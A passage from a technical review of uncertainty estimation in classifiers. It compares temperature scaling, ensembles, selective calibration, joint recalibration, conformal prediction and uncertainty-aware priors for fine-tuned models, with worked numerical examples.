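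The last row shows how ODIN's high temperature changes the ranking of inputs. As the temperature grows, ranking by maximum softmax probability approaches ranking by the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits. Of the other logits, the second-highest matters most for whether the answer is right, but it then has no more weight than the logits below it. That weight is smaller with 100 classes than with 10, which is consistent with ODIN lowering ResNet110's AUROC by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 on CIFAR-10. ODIN also alters the pixels, so temperature may not explain the whole drop.

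### The dispute over temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses the same operation as ODIN with a much lower temperature, and researchers disagree about whether it helps a model to abstain. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on the test set, which no user could do, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.24 points in their six comparisons. When they used a separate validation set, it fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

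The second result is probably weak evidence about temperature scaling itself. Both procedures fit a single temperature on many images, so the two temperatures should be similar. CIFAR has no official validation set, so researchers usually hold one out from the training data. If Zhu and colleagues did this, the networks with the lower figures were trained on fewer images, which could explain the drop.

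Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found that temperature scaling improved the ranking in most of their ImageNet classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot cite Cattelan and Silva (2023) as a second study that found such gains, and describe the gains as small but real.

The direction of the correction helps reconcile the studies. Among Galil and colleagues' models, the ranking tended to improve for the underconfident ones, which needed a temperature below 1, and to worsen for the overconfident ones. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately, using a class-weighted score that is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. All nine of its networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) were overconfident, but nine of its 13 ImageNet classifiers were underconfident.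 Small-image benchmarks therefore mostly test temperature scaling in the direction that doesn't help the ranking. They also have fewer classes, which leaves less room for inputs to change places in the ranking.

Ao and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Zhu and colleagues, and argued that calibration can help to find errors if the technique is suitable. For each class k they compute the average confidence minus the accuracy, scale these differences so that the largest is 1, and give the class its own temperature:

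T(k) = T × [1 + γ × difference(k)]

The parameter γ is tuned between −1 and 1. If γ is positive, an overconfident class gets a higher temperature than an underconfident one, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every class.

The method was tested on a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The test images were ranked by the entropy of their class probabilities, the most uncertain were sent to imaginary experts, and accuracy was measured on the rest. Ordinary training had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.77 percent. Temperature scaling lowered it to 1.40 percent and the class-wise version to 1.05 percent, and both also improved error detection. Label smoothing, focal loss and a refinement of each lowered ECE to between 1.86 and 3.10 percent but did not improve error detection. The network trained with label smoothing had the highest accuracy on the full test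 set, 65.5 percent, but no longer led once 5 percent of the images went to the experts.

These results agree with Zhu and colleagues' findings on the training methods and contradict them only on temperature scaling. The evidence for the disagreement is weak, because Ao and colleagues show curves without reporting AUROC or AURC. Entropy also depends on all the class probabilities, so a gain measured with entropy may not appear when maximum softmax probability is used instead.

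Other corrections that treat classes differently have done badly. Vector scaling, which fits a separate adjustment for every class, consistently lowered correctness AUROC in a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues. Rabanser and Papernot cite that result in advising against vector scaling for selective prediction. Ao and colleagues' method derives its temperatures from the class differences and one tuned number, so it is less able to overfit the validation data. That could explain its better result, although none of these studies compared the two methods directly.

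### Reordering and new information

Rabanser and Papernot explain the conflicting findings of Zhu et al. and Galil et al. by how much each method reorders the inputs by confidence. A strictly increasing correction moves no inputs, and temperature scaling usually moves few. The amount of reordering limits how much a method can improve or worsen the ranking, but doesn't determine which it does. ODIN, for example, reorders the inputs drastically and makes the ranking much worse. A method improves the ranking only if the new order reflects something about errors that the old confidence missed.

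They therefore compared temperature scaling with two methods that can add such information. The first was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different starting points. If the networks predict different classes for an image, the ensemble's confidence falls even when each network's own confidence is high. The second was self-adaptive training, which uses the network's predictions to relabel uncertain training images and adds an extra output for abstaining.

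On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot tested a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, each with five random seeds. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both slightly, and ensembles reduced excess AURC the most. The ensemble of small networks had an excess AURC of 0.065 and an ECE of 0.019.

The results were similar on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs in 196 classes of car. Rabanser gives the values in the thesis:

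| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Excess AURC | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| | ECE | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| | ECE | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| | ECE | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

In the small network, temperature scaling and the ensemble reached the same ECE of 0.025, but only the ensemble lowered excess AURC. Someone who compared them only by calibration would see no reason to train the ensemble's five networks.

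Self-adaptive training lowered the small network's excess AURC to 0.166 and its ECE to 0.058. The thesis lists excess AURCs of 0.26 and 0.23 for the two larger networks, about nine times the baseline. These are probably misprints for 0.026 and 0.023, since the accompanying text says the method narrowed the gap.

The ensemble's advantage may come partly from higher accuracy as well as better ranking. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy, which by itself tends to lower excess AURC. The table omits accuracy and correctness AUROC, so readers cannot use it to separate the two effects. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge a similar difficulty with methods such as self-adaptive training, mixup and focal loss, which change accuracy and ranking together.

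### From small image classifiers to current models

Some of these findings don't depend on the size of the network. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged in any model, and the energy score will rank an input that could belong to either of two familiar classes highly in a large model for the same reason as in a small one. A developer who uses a shift-detection score to decide when a model should abstain should therefore expect problems with any classifier.

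The measured sizes of the effects generalize much less well. Label smoothing lowered DenseNet's AUROC by more than 10 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on CIFAR-100, although both datasets contain the same kind of small photograph. Methods that lower confidence are also meant for overconfident models. Ao and colleagues found that most of their ImageNet transformers were underconfident, so these methods could make the calibration of such models worse. But seven of their eight combinations of a text classifier and a dataset were overconfident, so underconfidence is not a general feature of newer architectures.

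Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on a language model, Gemma 3. They used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the 4-billion-parameter version, temperature scaling lowered ECE without narrowing the gap to a perfect ranking. An ensemble of five copies, each fine-tuned separately by training a small number of added weights, reduced both. This matches the image results, but Rabanser and Papernot call the work preliminary and warn that small changes to the prompt can outweigh the effects they wanted to isolate.

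They also compared the model with its 12-billion-parameter version and concluded that greater capacity reduces the gap. The larger model has a lower excess AURC, but its higher accuracy could explain the difference. The last column shows each value divided by −a × ln(a), the excess AURC of random scores at the same accuracy a.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of the random value |
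|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

By this rough yardstick, tripling the number of parameters made the model more accurate but no better at ranking its own errors.

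## Methods that aim at two or three properties at once

Most of the methods in the controlled experiments improved one property and left another unchanged or worse. A few methods aim to improve several properties together. Some change how the network is trained, and others add a second component that decides which inputs to answer. Methods of the second kind usually answer fewer inputs in exchange for their gains.

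### Flat minima

To search for flat minima, Zhu and colleagues combined two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights w that keep the loss L low even after the worst small change e:

minimize over w: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
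3. Compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

The second technique averages the weights from many points late in training. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but each training step requires computing two gradients, so training takes roughly twice as long.

The argument for flat minima is that a slight change to a network's weights can make it misclassify images it had classified correctly by a small margin. Keeping the loss low for all nearby weights therefore requires larger margins on correct answers, which should separate their confidence from that of errors. Zhu and colleagues report that the method lowered confidence on errors while maintaining it on correct answers, improved calibration, and detected unknown classes well. The gains in finding errors held under covariate shift and when some classes had far fewer training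 images than others.

This is the most attractive result of its kind, because the method needs no outlier data and doesn't have to abstain. The explanation that flatness causes the improvement is less certain. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes how sharply the loss rises around the weights. Two networks can therefore differ in flatness and have identical calibration, ranking and shift detection. So flatness alone cannot be the cause, although the training procedure may still work.

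### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

Selective prediction normally withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, proposed withholding those whose stated probability is likely to be wrong. If a patient has a 30 percent risk of lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" is quite likely to be right, but the doctor needs to know about the 30 percent. Their goal, selective calibration, applies the calibration condition only to accepted inputs:

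P(y = 1 | f(x) = p, x accepted) = p

Here f(x) is the model's probability that the outcome y is 1. For a classifier with many classes, y = 1 means its answer is right.

Model A from the earlier example shows that better selective prediction can mean worse calibration. Its confidence is always 0.80. Suppose all its errors are on blurred photographs. Rejecting those photographs raises accuracy from 80 to 100 percent, which is ideal for selective prediction, but confidence on the rest is still 0.80, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. A selector designed only for calibration would not need to reject any photographs, because ECE is already 0 without rejection.

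Fisch and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small selector network. Its inputs are the model's class probabilities and four measures of how unusual the input is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. Shift detection is therefore one ingredient of the decision. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Make altered copies of the training data, for example by rotating images or changing their contrast.
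2. Measure calibration error on the inputs that the selector would accept from each copy.
3. Update the selector using the copies with the largest errors.

A threshold chosen on unlabelled data then sets the coverage.

The researchers tested selective calibration on lung scans and on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with kinds of corruption absent from training. The lung model was trained on data from a screening trial at 33 hospitals and tested on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, where the patients and types of scan were more varied. Across the tasks, selective calibration lowered the area under the curve of calibration error against coverage by 18 to 25 percent relative to typical alternatives such as rejecting the least confident predictions. Rejecting the most unusual inputs sometimes made calibration worse than not abstaining.

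On the lung scans, abstaining when confidence was low left mostly patients with a very low predicted risk. It excluded a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer, for whom the model mattered most. The trained selector accepted patients whose mix of risks was much closer to that of the whole population.

The loss used for training does not quite match the stated goal, however. Fisch and colleagues prove that their ideal measure is zero exactly when the accepted predictions are calibrated, but they train on an upper bound that is easier to compute. The bound uses the squared difference between outcome and confidence. For inputs with confidence r and true probability q, this averages

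q × (1 − q) + (q − r)²

Only the second term measures miscalibration. At a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated group with q = 0.8 has an average of 0.16, while an underconfident group with q = 0.9 has an average of 0.10. The loss therefore favours keeping the underconfident group. An overconfident group with q = 0.7 has an average of 0.22, so the loss works as intended for overconfident predictions, which are common on corrupted images.

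The method also depends on someone choosing suitable alterations by hand. For the lung data, the alterations only changed how often each hospital's scans appeared, which Fisch and colleagues call a relatively weak simulation of shift.

### Training the selector and the recalibrator together

A selector can reject inputs for which the model's probabilities are misleading, but it can't correct the probabilities of those it keeps. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore combined selection with temperature scaling or a similar correction in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. They argue that the two should be trained jointly, since the best temperature depends on which inputs remain and the best selection depends on the temperature.

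Suppose a two-class model receives 80 ordinary inputs and 20 outliers and may reject 20 of the 100. It is underconfident on ordinary inputs (confidence 0.70, accuracy 0.90) and overconfident on outliers (confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.80). The table gives the ECE on accepted inputs when the selector minimizes ECE and the temperature minimizes the usual log loss.

| Procedure | Inputs rejected | ECE |
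|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 20 ordinary inputs | 0.19 |
| Temperature scaling alone | None | 0.16 |
| Selection, then temperature scaling | 20 ordinary inputs | 0.18 |
| Temperature scaling, then selection | 20 outliers | 0.15 |
| Both together | 20 outliers | 0 |

If selection comes first, the selector rejects ordinary inputs instead of outliers, because the ordinary inputs have the larger gap between confidence and accuracy before correction. If temperature scaling comes first, the fitted temperature is a compromise between the two groups, and rejecting the outliers afterwards does not change it. Zollo and colleagues prove a similar result for a mixture of ordinary data and outliers. Under their assumptions, some calibration error remains after selection alone, recalibration alone, or one followed by the other in either order, but a joint solution can remove it all.

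One algorithm first fits a recalibrator, then trains it together with a selector that takes the model's internal features as input. The loss is the log loss of the corrected confidence on accepted inputs, plus a penalty for missing the target coverage. Tests on ImageNet and a set of lymph-node images used four coverage levels from 75 to 90 percent. The joint method had a lower calibration error than every ordinary recalibration method tested in seven of the eight settings.

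The results were less clear when the test data had shifted. One task, RxRx1, was to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells had received. The other was to classify corrupted CIFAR-100 images with CLIP. The values are averages over coverages from 50 to 100 percent.

| Method | RxRx1 ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.308 | 0.274 | 0.071 | 0.438 |
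| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.274 | 0.041 | 0.438 |
| Temperature scaling, then rejecting low confidence | 0.071 | 0.353 | 0.048 | 0.553 |
| Temperature scaling, then trained selector | 0.036 | 0.219 | 0.030 | 0.507 |
| Both trained together | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.026 | 0.500 |

Rejecting low-confidence answers gave the highest accuracy on both datasets but worse calibration than temperature scaling alone. The trained selectors had the best calibration, but on RxRx1 it came with lower accuracy. Most of the improvement on RxRx1 came from temperature scaling, which doesn't require a selector.

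Zollo and colleagues compared joint and sequential training using three losses on each dataset. By ECE, joint training was better in two of the six comparisons, sequential training was better in three, and one was a tie, so the table doesn't support joint training as a general rule. They suggest that the shift in RxRx1 changed the best temperature for the accepted inputs, so a temperature tuned closely to the selection no longer fitted.

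The log loss may also explain the fall in accuracy on RxRx1. A calibrated prediction with confidence 0.50 has an expected log loss of 0.69, while one with confidence 0.05 has an expected log loss of 0.20. The selector can therefore lower its loss by keeping answers that are almost certainly wrong, as long as their confidence is suitably low. The model was right on only 18 percent of the validation images, so there were many such answers to keep.

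### One rule for errors and unknown classes

Other researchers combined selective prediction with shift detection but did not address calibration. Their methods aim to reject an input if the answer is probably wrong or the input probably belongs to no known class. One of these failures may do much more harm than the other, so the rejection rule should treat them separately.

Let a wrong answer on a familiar input cost 1, abstaining on a familiar input cost d, and answering an outlier cost k. Abstaining on an outlier costs nothing. If π is the share of familiar inputs, comparing the expected cost of answering x with that of abstaining gives the best rule. The model should abstain when

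[1 − max over y of P(y | x, familiar)] + k × [(1 − π) / π] × [p(x | outlier) / p(x | familiar)] > d

In 2023, Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule that decides when a model should abstain by adding two terms. The first is the chance of an error if the input is familiar. The second is a density ratio between outliers and familiar inputs, weighted by how common outliers are and how heavily they are penalized. With no outliers, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, and with a perfect classifier, it depends only on the density ratio.

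The earlier one-dimensional example, with class centres at −2 and 2 and outliers spread evenly from −20 to 20, shows how the costs work. The table gives the left side of the rule for two values of k, assuming that one input in ten is an outlier and d = 0.1.

| Input | k = 1 | Decision | k = 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.55 | abstain | 0.65 | abstain |
| x = 2 | 0.01 | answer | 0.04 | answer |
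| x = 3.5 | 0.04 | answer | 0.13 | abstain |

Tripling the penalty for answering an outlier mainly moves the outer boundary, whereas lowering d makes the model abstain more both between the classes and far from them.

The density ratio is again the difficult part, because it can't be estimated from familiar training data alone. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed either replacing it with an existing detection score or estimating it from unlabelled inputs that include both familiar examples and outliers. The second option suits a deployed system, which collects such a mixture anyway, but the estimate is out of date as soon as new kinds of outlier arrive.

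Xia and Bouganis had combined two scores by multiplication in 2022, without needing outliers for training. With maximum softmax probability s and a familiarity score u, their method ranks inputs for rejection by

(1 − s) × [1 + exp(−b × (u − a))]

The constants a and b come from familiar data. For a familiar input, the bracket is close to 1 and the ranking depends almost entirely on s, so error detection suffers little. For an unfamiliar input, the bracket grows and magnifies the classifier's uncertainty, 1 − s. If that uncertainty is tiny, even a large bracket may not be enough to reject the input. At x = 10 in the example, the true value of 1 − s is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the bracket would have to exceed 10¹⁶ for the product to reach a threshold of 0.1. The optimal rule avoids this problem by using a sum, in which a large density ratio is enough to reject the input whatever the classifier's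 confidence.

In 2024 Liang, Peng and Sun extended the problem to covariate shift and proposed scores based on the margin between the two largest logits. Unlike the largest logit or the energy score, this margin stays small when an image strongly resembles two classes.

### Repairing calibration after training for shift detection

Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), trains for calibration, selective prediction and shift detection by adding the goals one at a time. None of the methods with a selector had trained for all three. An earlier version of the work appeared as *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024).

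The method uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions of several networks drawn from those ranges. Its training objective is

Bayesian training loss + γ₁ × calibration penalty + γ₂ × outlier penalty

For each outlier x in the training set, the outlier penalty is −Σ ln p(k), summed over all classes k. It is lowest when every class has the same probability, so it resembles the outlier exposure that Zhu and colleagues tested. The procedure has three steps:

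1. Train the network on familiar images with the calibration penalty.
2. Fine-tune it with the outlier penalty as well.
3. Train a selector to reject inputs where confidence and accuracy are likely to differ.

Huang trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and took the outliers from TinyImageNet. The calibration penalty halved ECE in the Bayesian network and cut it by more than 20 percent in a non-Bayesian one, but did not help detect outliers. The outlier penalty raised the detection probability to nearly 1. It also worsened performance on familiar images, most clearly in a further experiment on CIFAR-10, especially for a non-Bayesian network with the calibration penalty.

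The selector repaired the damage, but only by leaving many images unanswered. On CIFAR-100, the full method beat the same method without the calibration penalty on accuracy, ECE and detection only when it answered fewer than about half of the familiar images. At that coverage, Huang reports a 25 percent improvement in accuracy over a standard network, a 20 percent drop in ECE and a 50 percent improvement in detection probability. On CIFAR-10, the method answered a larger share of the images (70 percent), with about 99 percent accuracy and an ECE below 1 percent.

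Comparing the full method with a standard network that answers everything overstates the method's benefit, because any reasonable way of abstaining on half the images would raise accuracy. The detection test was also easier than it appears, because the 6,000 outliers used for training and the 4,000 used for testing in the CIFAR-100 experiment came from the same collection. The result therefore doesn't show how well the network would detect a kind of outlier it wasn't trained on.

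The detection probability also has a fault in that it ignores whether familiar or foreign inputs get higher confidence. It equals ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' confidence distributions. Model B from the earlier example has a detection probability of 0.60, better than the 0.50 of guessing, even though its shift AUROC is only 0.40.

Huang also claims that ordinary selective classification requires a well-calibrated model, but model B shows that this is too strong. The thesis does improve on the loss that Fisch and colleagues used to train the selector. Huang's version multiplies the signed differences between outcome and confidence for pairs of inputs. For two separate inputs from a calibrated group, this product averages zero, so the loss no longer favours predictions merely because their outcomes are certain.

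### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

All of these methods leave someone to choose a threshold, and good average results don't guarantee an error rate. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for any trained classifier by replacing its single answer with a set of classes. To keep the chance of missing the true class below α, it takes n labelled examples that were not used for training and proceeds as follows:

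1. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of each example.
2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest, and take the one at position α × (n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every class whose probability reaches the threshold.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the n examples, its true class is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. The set therefore contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

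A system can abstain whenever the set does not contain exactly one class. However, the guarantee applies to all inputs taken together, and the misses may be concentrated among those that the system answers. At coverage c, the selective risk can be as high as α / c. With α = 0.1 and half the inputs answered, up to 20 percent of the answers could be wrong.

Guaranteeing selective risk directly requires testing the answered cases. For a threshold fixed in advance, 299 answered test cases without an error are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Trying many thresholds on the same cases and keeping the best one requires a correction for the number tried.

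Conformal methods also differ in what their guarantees average over. Huang tested two methods on medical image segmentation, aiming to limit the share of an object's pixels that the model missed in the worst cases. One method kept this risk below 0.2 only on average over possible calibration datasets, and exceeded the limit for more than a fifth of them. The other used an upper confidence bound and met its target of staying within the limit 80 percent of the time. The second guarantee is more useful to a hospital, which usually has one calibration dataset.

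Another method in the thesis gives a guarantee for the accepted inputs alone. A small model handles an input when its prediction is likely to agree closely enough with that of a large model, and passes the rest to the large model. To set the threshold, the method estimates the share of accepted inputs that fail this standard:

estimated share = [N / (1 + n)] × (1 + failures accepted among the n validation inputs) / (number accepted among the N new inputs)

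If n and N are both 1,000, and a threshold accepts 500 new inputs and 24 failures from the validation set, the estimate is about 0.05. Choosing the threshold so that the estimate stays below δ keeps the expected share of failures among accepted inputs below δ.

Conformal guarantees no longer hold under shift because the calibration examples don't represent the new inputs. Suppose conformal sets miss the true class for 4 percent of sharp photographs and 34 percent of blurred ones. If 20 percent of photographs are blurred, the overall miss rate is 10 percent, as guaranteed. If 40 percent are blurred, it rises to 16 percent with the same threshold. The problem is worse for inputs from unknown classes, because no set can contain their true class. If such inputs make up a tenth of the total, a 10 percent miss rate on the rest becomes 19 percent overall.

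Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore conformal prediction's coverage guarantee under covariate shift. Their method weights each calibration example by the ratio of its input's density after the shift to its density before. It requires knowing this ratio and, like multicalibration, does not protect against unknown classes.

The same ranking argument can limit false alarms in a shift detector. If the FPR95 threshold is set on calibration data, the detector will flag about 5 percent of new inputs from the familiar distribution, but nothing guarantees how many outliers it will catch.

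## Fine-tuned vision and text classifiers

Zhu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, but developers now often start from a foundation model and fine-tune it on a few hundred or a few thousand of their own labelled examples. Fine-tuning usually makes the model more accurate. It can also make the model's confidence scores less reliable, because a small training set contains little information about how often the model will be wrong on new inputs, and none about inputs outside the task.

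### Four ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

Prompt tuning leaves all the model's weights unchanged and learns a few vectors that the model processes before each input, as if they were extra words. Last-layer training changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into logits. The table compares the four methods for a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096. The adapters have rank 8 and are applied to two matrices per layer, the prompt has 16 vectors, and the task has ten classes.

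| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 7 billion |
| Low-rank adapters | A correction to selected matrices | 4.2 million |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors placed before the input | 65,536 |
| Last-layer training | The final layer | 40,970 |

Even the smallest of these parameter counts is far larger than the typical number of labelled examples. Training fewer parameters saves memory and computation, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* reports that most existing prompt-learning methods overfit the fine-tuning data, although they add few parameters.

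### How a few examples produce too much confidence

The simplest case is a last layer that chooses between two classes. For an input with features x, its log-odds are w · x, where w is a list of 4,096 weights. Fitting 100 training examples means solving 100 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If no example's features are a linear combination of the other examples' features, some w will produce any chosen set of log-odds. The layer can therefore fit all 100 labels perfectly, including any that are wrong.

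Training doesn't stop making the model more confident once it has fitted the labels. If the labelled class has log-odds m, the loss on that example is

ln(1 + exp(−m))

At m = 2, the labelled class has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling w raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.018. Longer training therefore keeps increasing w, which raises confidence on new inputs but not accuracy. If the model gets 90 percent of new inputs right, its ECE approaches 0.10.

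Increasing w damages only calibration because, with two classes, it doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence. The same is true of temperature scaling. Fitting wrong labels does more harm because it changes the relative sizes of the weights, which can change both the answers and their ranking by confidence.

The training loss does not depend on unfamiliar inputs. Each training step changes w by a combination of the 100 examples' features, so in the other 3,996 or more directions, w keeps its starting value unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights. An unfamiliar input may differ from the training examples in those directions, and the classifier's confidence then depends partly on the starting values of w. Unusually strong features can also raise confidence without justification. If an input's features are all three times as large, log-odds of 1 become log-odds of 3, and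 confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.95.

Full fine-tuning and adapters also change the model's features. The loss rewards only distinctions between the labelled classes, so training may erase differences that would have revealed an unfamiliar input. For example, the loss for a dog-breed classifier does not reward preserving the features that distinguish coyotes from dogs.

### Text classifiers

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, found the expected overfitting in language models that sort texts by sentiment, news category or intent. A language model gives probabilities for pieces of text called tokens, so the researchers first had to turn these into class probabilities. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each class name and divided by the total for all the classes:

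P(class k | text) = P(name of class k | prompt) / [sum over all classes of P(class name | prompt)]

Without adaptation, this formula gave extremely poor probabilities. One possible reason is that it divides by the class names' total probability, which hides how small that total is. Suppose a model gives "educational institution" a probability of 0.020 and "company" a probability of 0.005, with the rest going to other ways of starting a reply. If these are the only two classes, the formula gives a confidence of 0.80. A text that fits neither class might get 0.00020 and 0.00005, which also gives a confidence of 0.80. The total before division might therefore help detect semantic shift, much as the energy score uses information that softmax discards.

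LoRA fine-tuning greatly improved the models' decisions, but their probabilities could still have been better. Recalibrating the fine-tuned models on the same examples did not change their performance.

Fitting a temperature to the training texts can make a fine-tuned model more overconfident on new ones. Suppose a model is right on all 100 of its training texts, with an average confidence of 0.99, but on only 85 percent of new texts, with an average confidence of 0.97. It appears slightly underconfident on the training texts, so a temperature fitted to them would raise its confidence further. Holding back some examples for recalibration avoids this problem but leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues found that such a split was also suboptimal, and their three-stage training strategy, which combines fine-tuning with recalibration, gave the best probabilities and the lowest error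 rates.

They also found that temperature scaling was often ineffective for language models. An affine correction, which rescales and also adds a constant for each class, did significantly better and sometimes came close to fine-tuning alone. A language model may favour one class name regardless of the text. If the log-odds of "positive" are always 2 too high, a mildly negative review with correct log-odds of −1 gets log-odds of 1 and the wrong label. Temperature scaling can't change the sign, but subtracting 2 corrects both the label and its probability.

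An affine correction can also change how predictions rank by confidence, so it may help or harm selective prediction. Vector scaling, a related method, lowered correctness AUROC in image classifiers.

Estienne and colleagues judged probabilities mainly by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. They argue against choosing a system by ECE and cite results by Tian and colleagues on trivia questions, where the calibrated probabilities had the best ECE but the original ones had the best Brier score. Calibration had made it harder to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

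That is a good reason to prefer cross-entropy when choosing between complete systems. But a lower cross-entropy doesn't show whether calibration or ranking improved, and a test on familiar texts doesn't measure how a system performs on unfamiliar ones.

### A prior that favours uncertainty

Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, addressed the missing information about unfamiliar inputs. Their method uses Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior, a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and updates it with the training data. Their prior favours weights that make the model highly uncertain on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data, whereas an ordinary prior favours small weights.

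The idea of describing a prior by its effect on predictions is older. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) explains such a prior as "pseudo-data", using the example of estimating a coin's chance of landing heads. A Beta(11, 11) prior has the same effect on the most probable estimate as seeing ten heads and ten tails in advance. If three real tosses then all land heads, the estimate is 13/23, or 0.57, whereas without the prior it would be 1. Similarly, a classifier's prior can act like extra inputs on which the classifier should be uncertain.

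Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, set out the steps for a prior of this kind, following a 2024 version of Rudner and colleagues' work. They begin with a set of context inputs on which the model ought to be uncertain. Let θ be a setting of the weights, and let z = 1 mean that θ produces this uncertainty. By Bayes' rule, the new prior is

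p(θ | z = 1) ∝ p(z = 1 | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is an ordinary prior. One way to write the other factor is exp(−penalty), where the penalty is high when the model is confident on the context inputs.

Suppose there is one context input, two classes and a penalty equal to the squared log-odds. Two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives the context input log-odds of 3 and the other 0.5. The penalties are 9 and 0.25, so if p(θ) is the same for both, the more uncertain setting is exp(8.75), or about 6,300, times as probable as the other under the new prior.

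Computing the exact distribution over all the weights after training is infeasible. The method therefore uses variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one, q, closest to the exact answer. A common choice for q gives each weight its own mean and variance. Training maximizes

E over q of [ln p(labels | inputs, θ)] − KL(q ‖ p) − E over q of [cost(θ)]

The first term rewards weights that fit the labels. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q has moved from the ordinary prior. The last term penalizes confidence on the context inputs. The normalizing constant of the new prior doesn't depend on q, so the method doesn't need to compute it. Predictions are averages over several draws from q, as in Huang's Bayesian network.

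If q allows only one setting of the weights, training amounts to fitting the labels with one penalty on the weights and another on confident predictions on context data. This is very similar to outlier exposure, which slightly lowered correctness AUROC in most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But Rudner and colleagues report that their prior significantly improved selective prediction, calibration and semantic shift detection on image and text classification tasks.

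This is the most direct evidence that one change to fine-tuning can improve all three properties. The gain in shift detection is the easiest to explain, because the prior is designed to make the model uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Selective prediction improves only if the context inputs share features with the familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. For example, if the model's errors are mostly on blurred photographs and the context inputs are also blurred, the prior lowers confidence in wrong answers. But if the context inputs are drawings of dogs that the model can identify, the prior lowers confidence in correct answers.

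Choosing context inputs therefore means making assumptions about what the model will get wrong and which outliers will appear. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes two choices from earlier work: random single-colour images made from the training data, and a real dataset related to the training data. If the network's predictions change smoothly, its uncertainty extends to inputs close to the context set. Single-colour images need no second dataset, but a network might learn to be uncertain about flat colours and remain confident about coyotes. Related photographs are closer to the difficult cases, but some may look so much like familiar inputs that the prior lowers confidence in good answers. The limit that Fang and colleagues identified applies to both choices, because future outliers may be unlike either kind of context.

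### A test on hospital data

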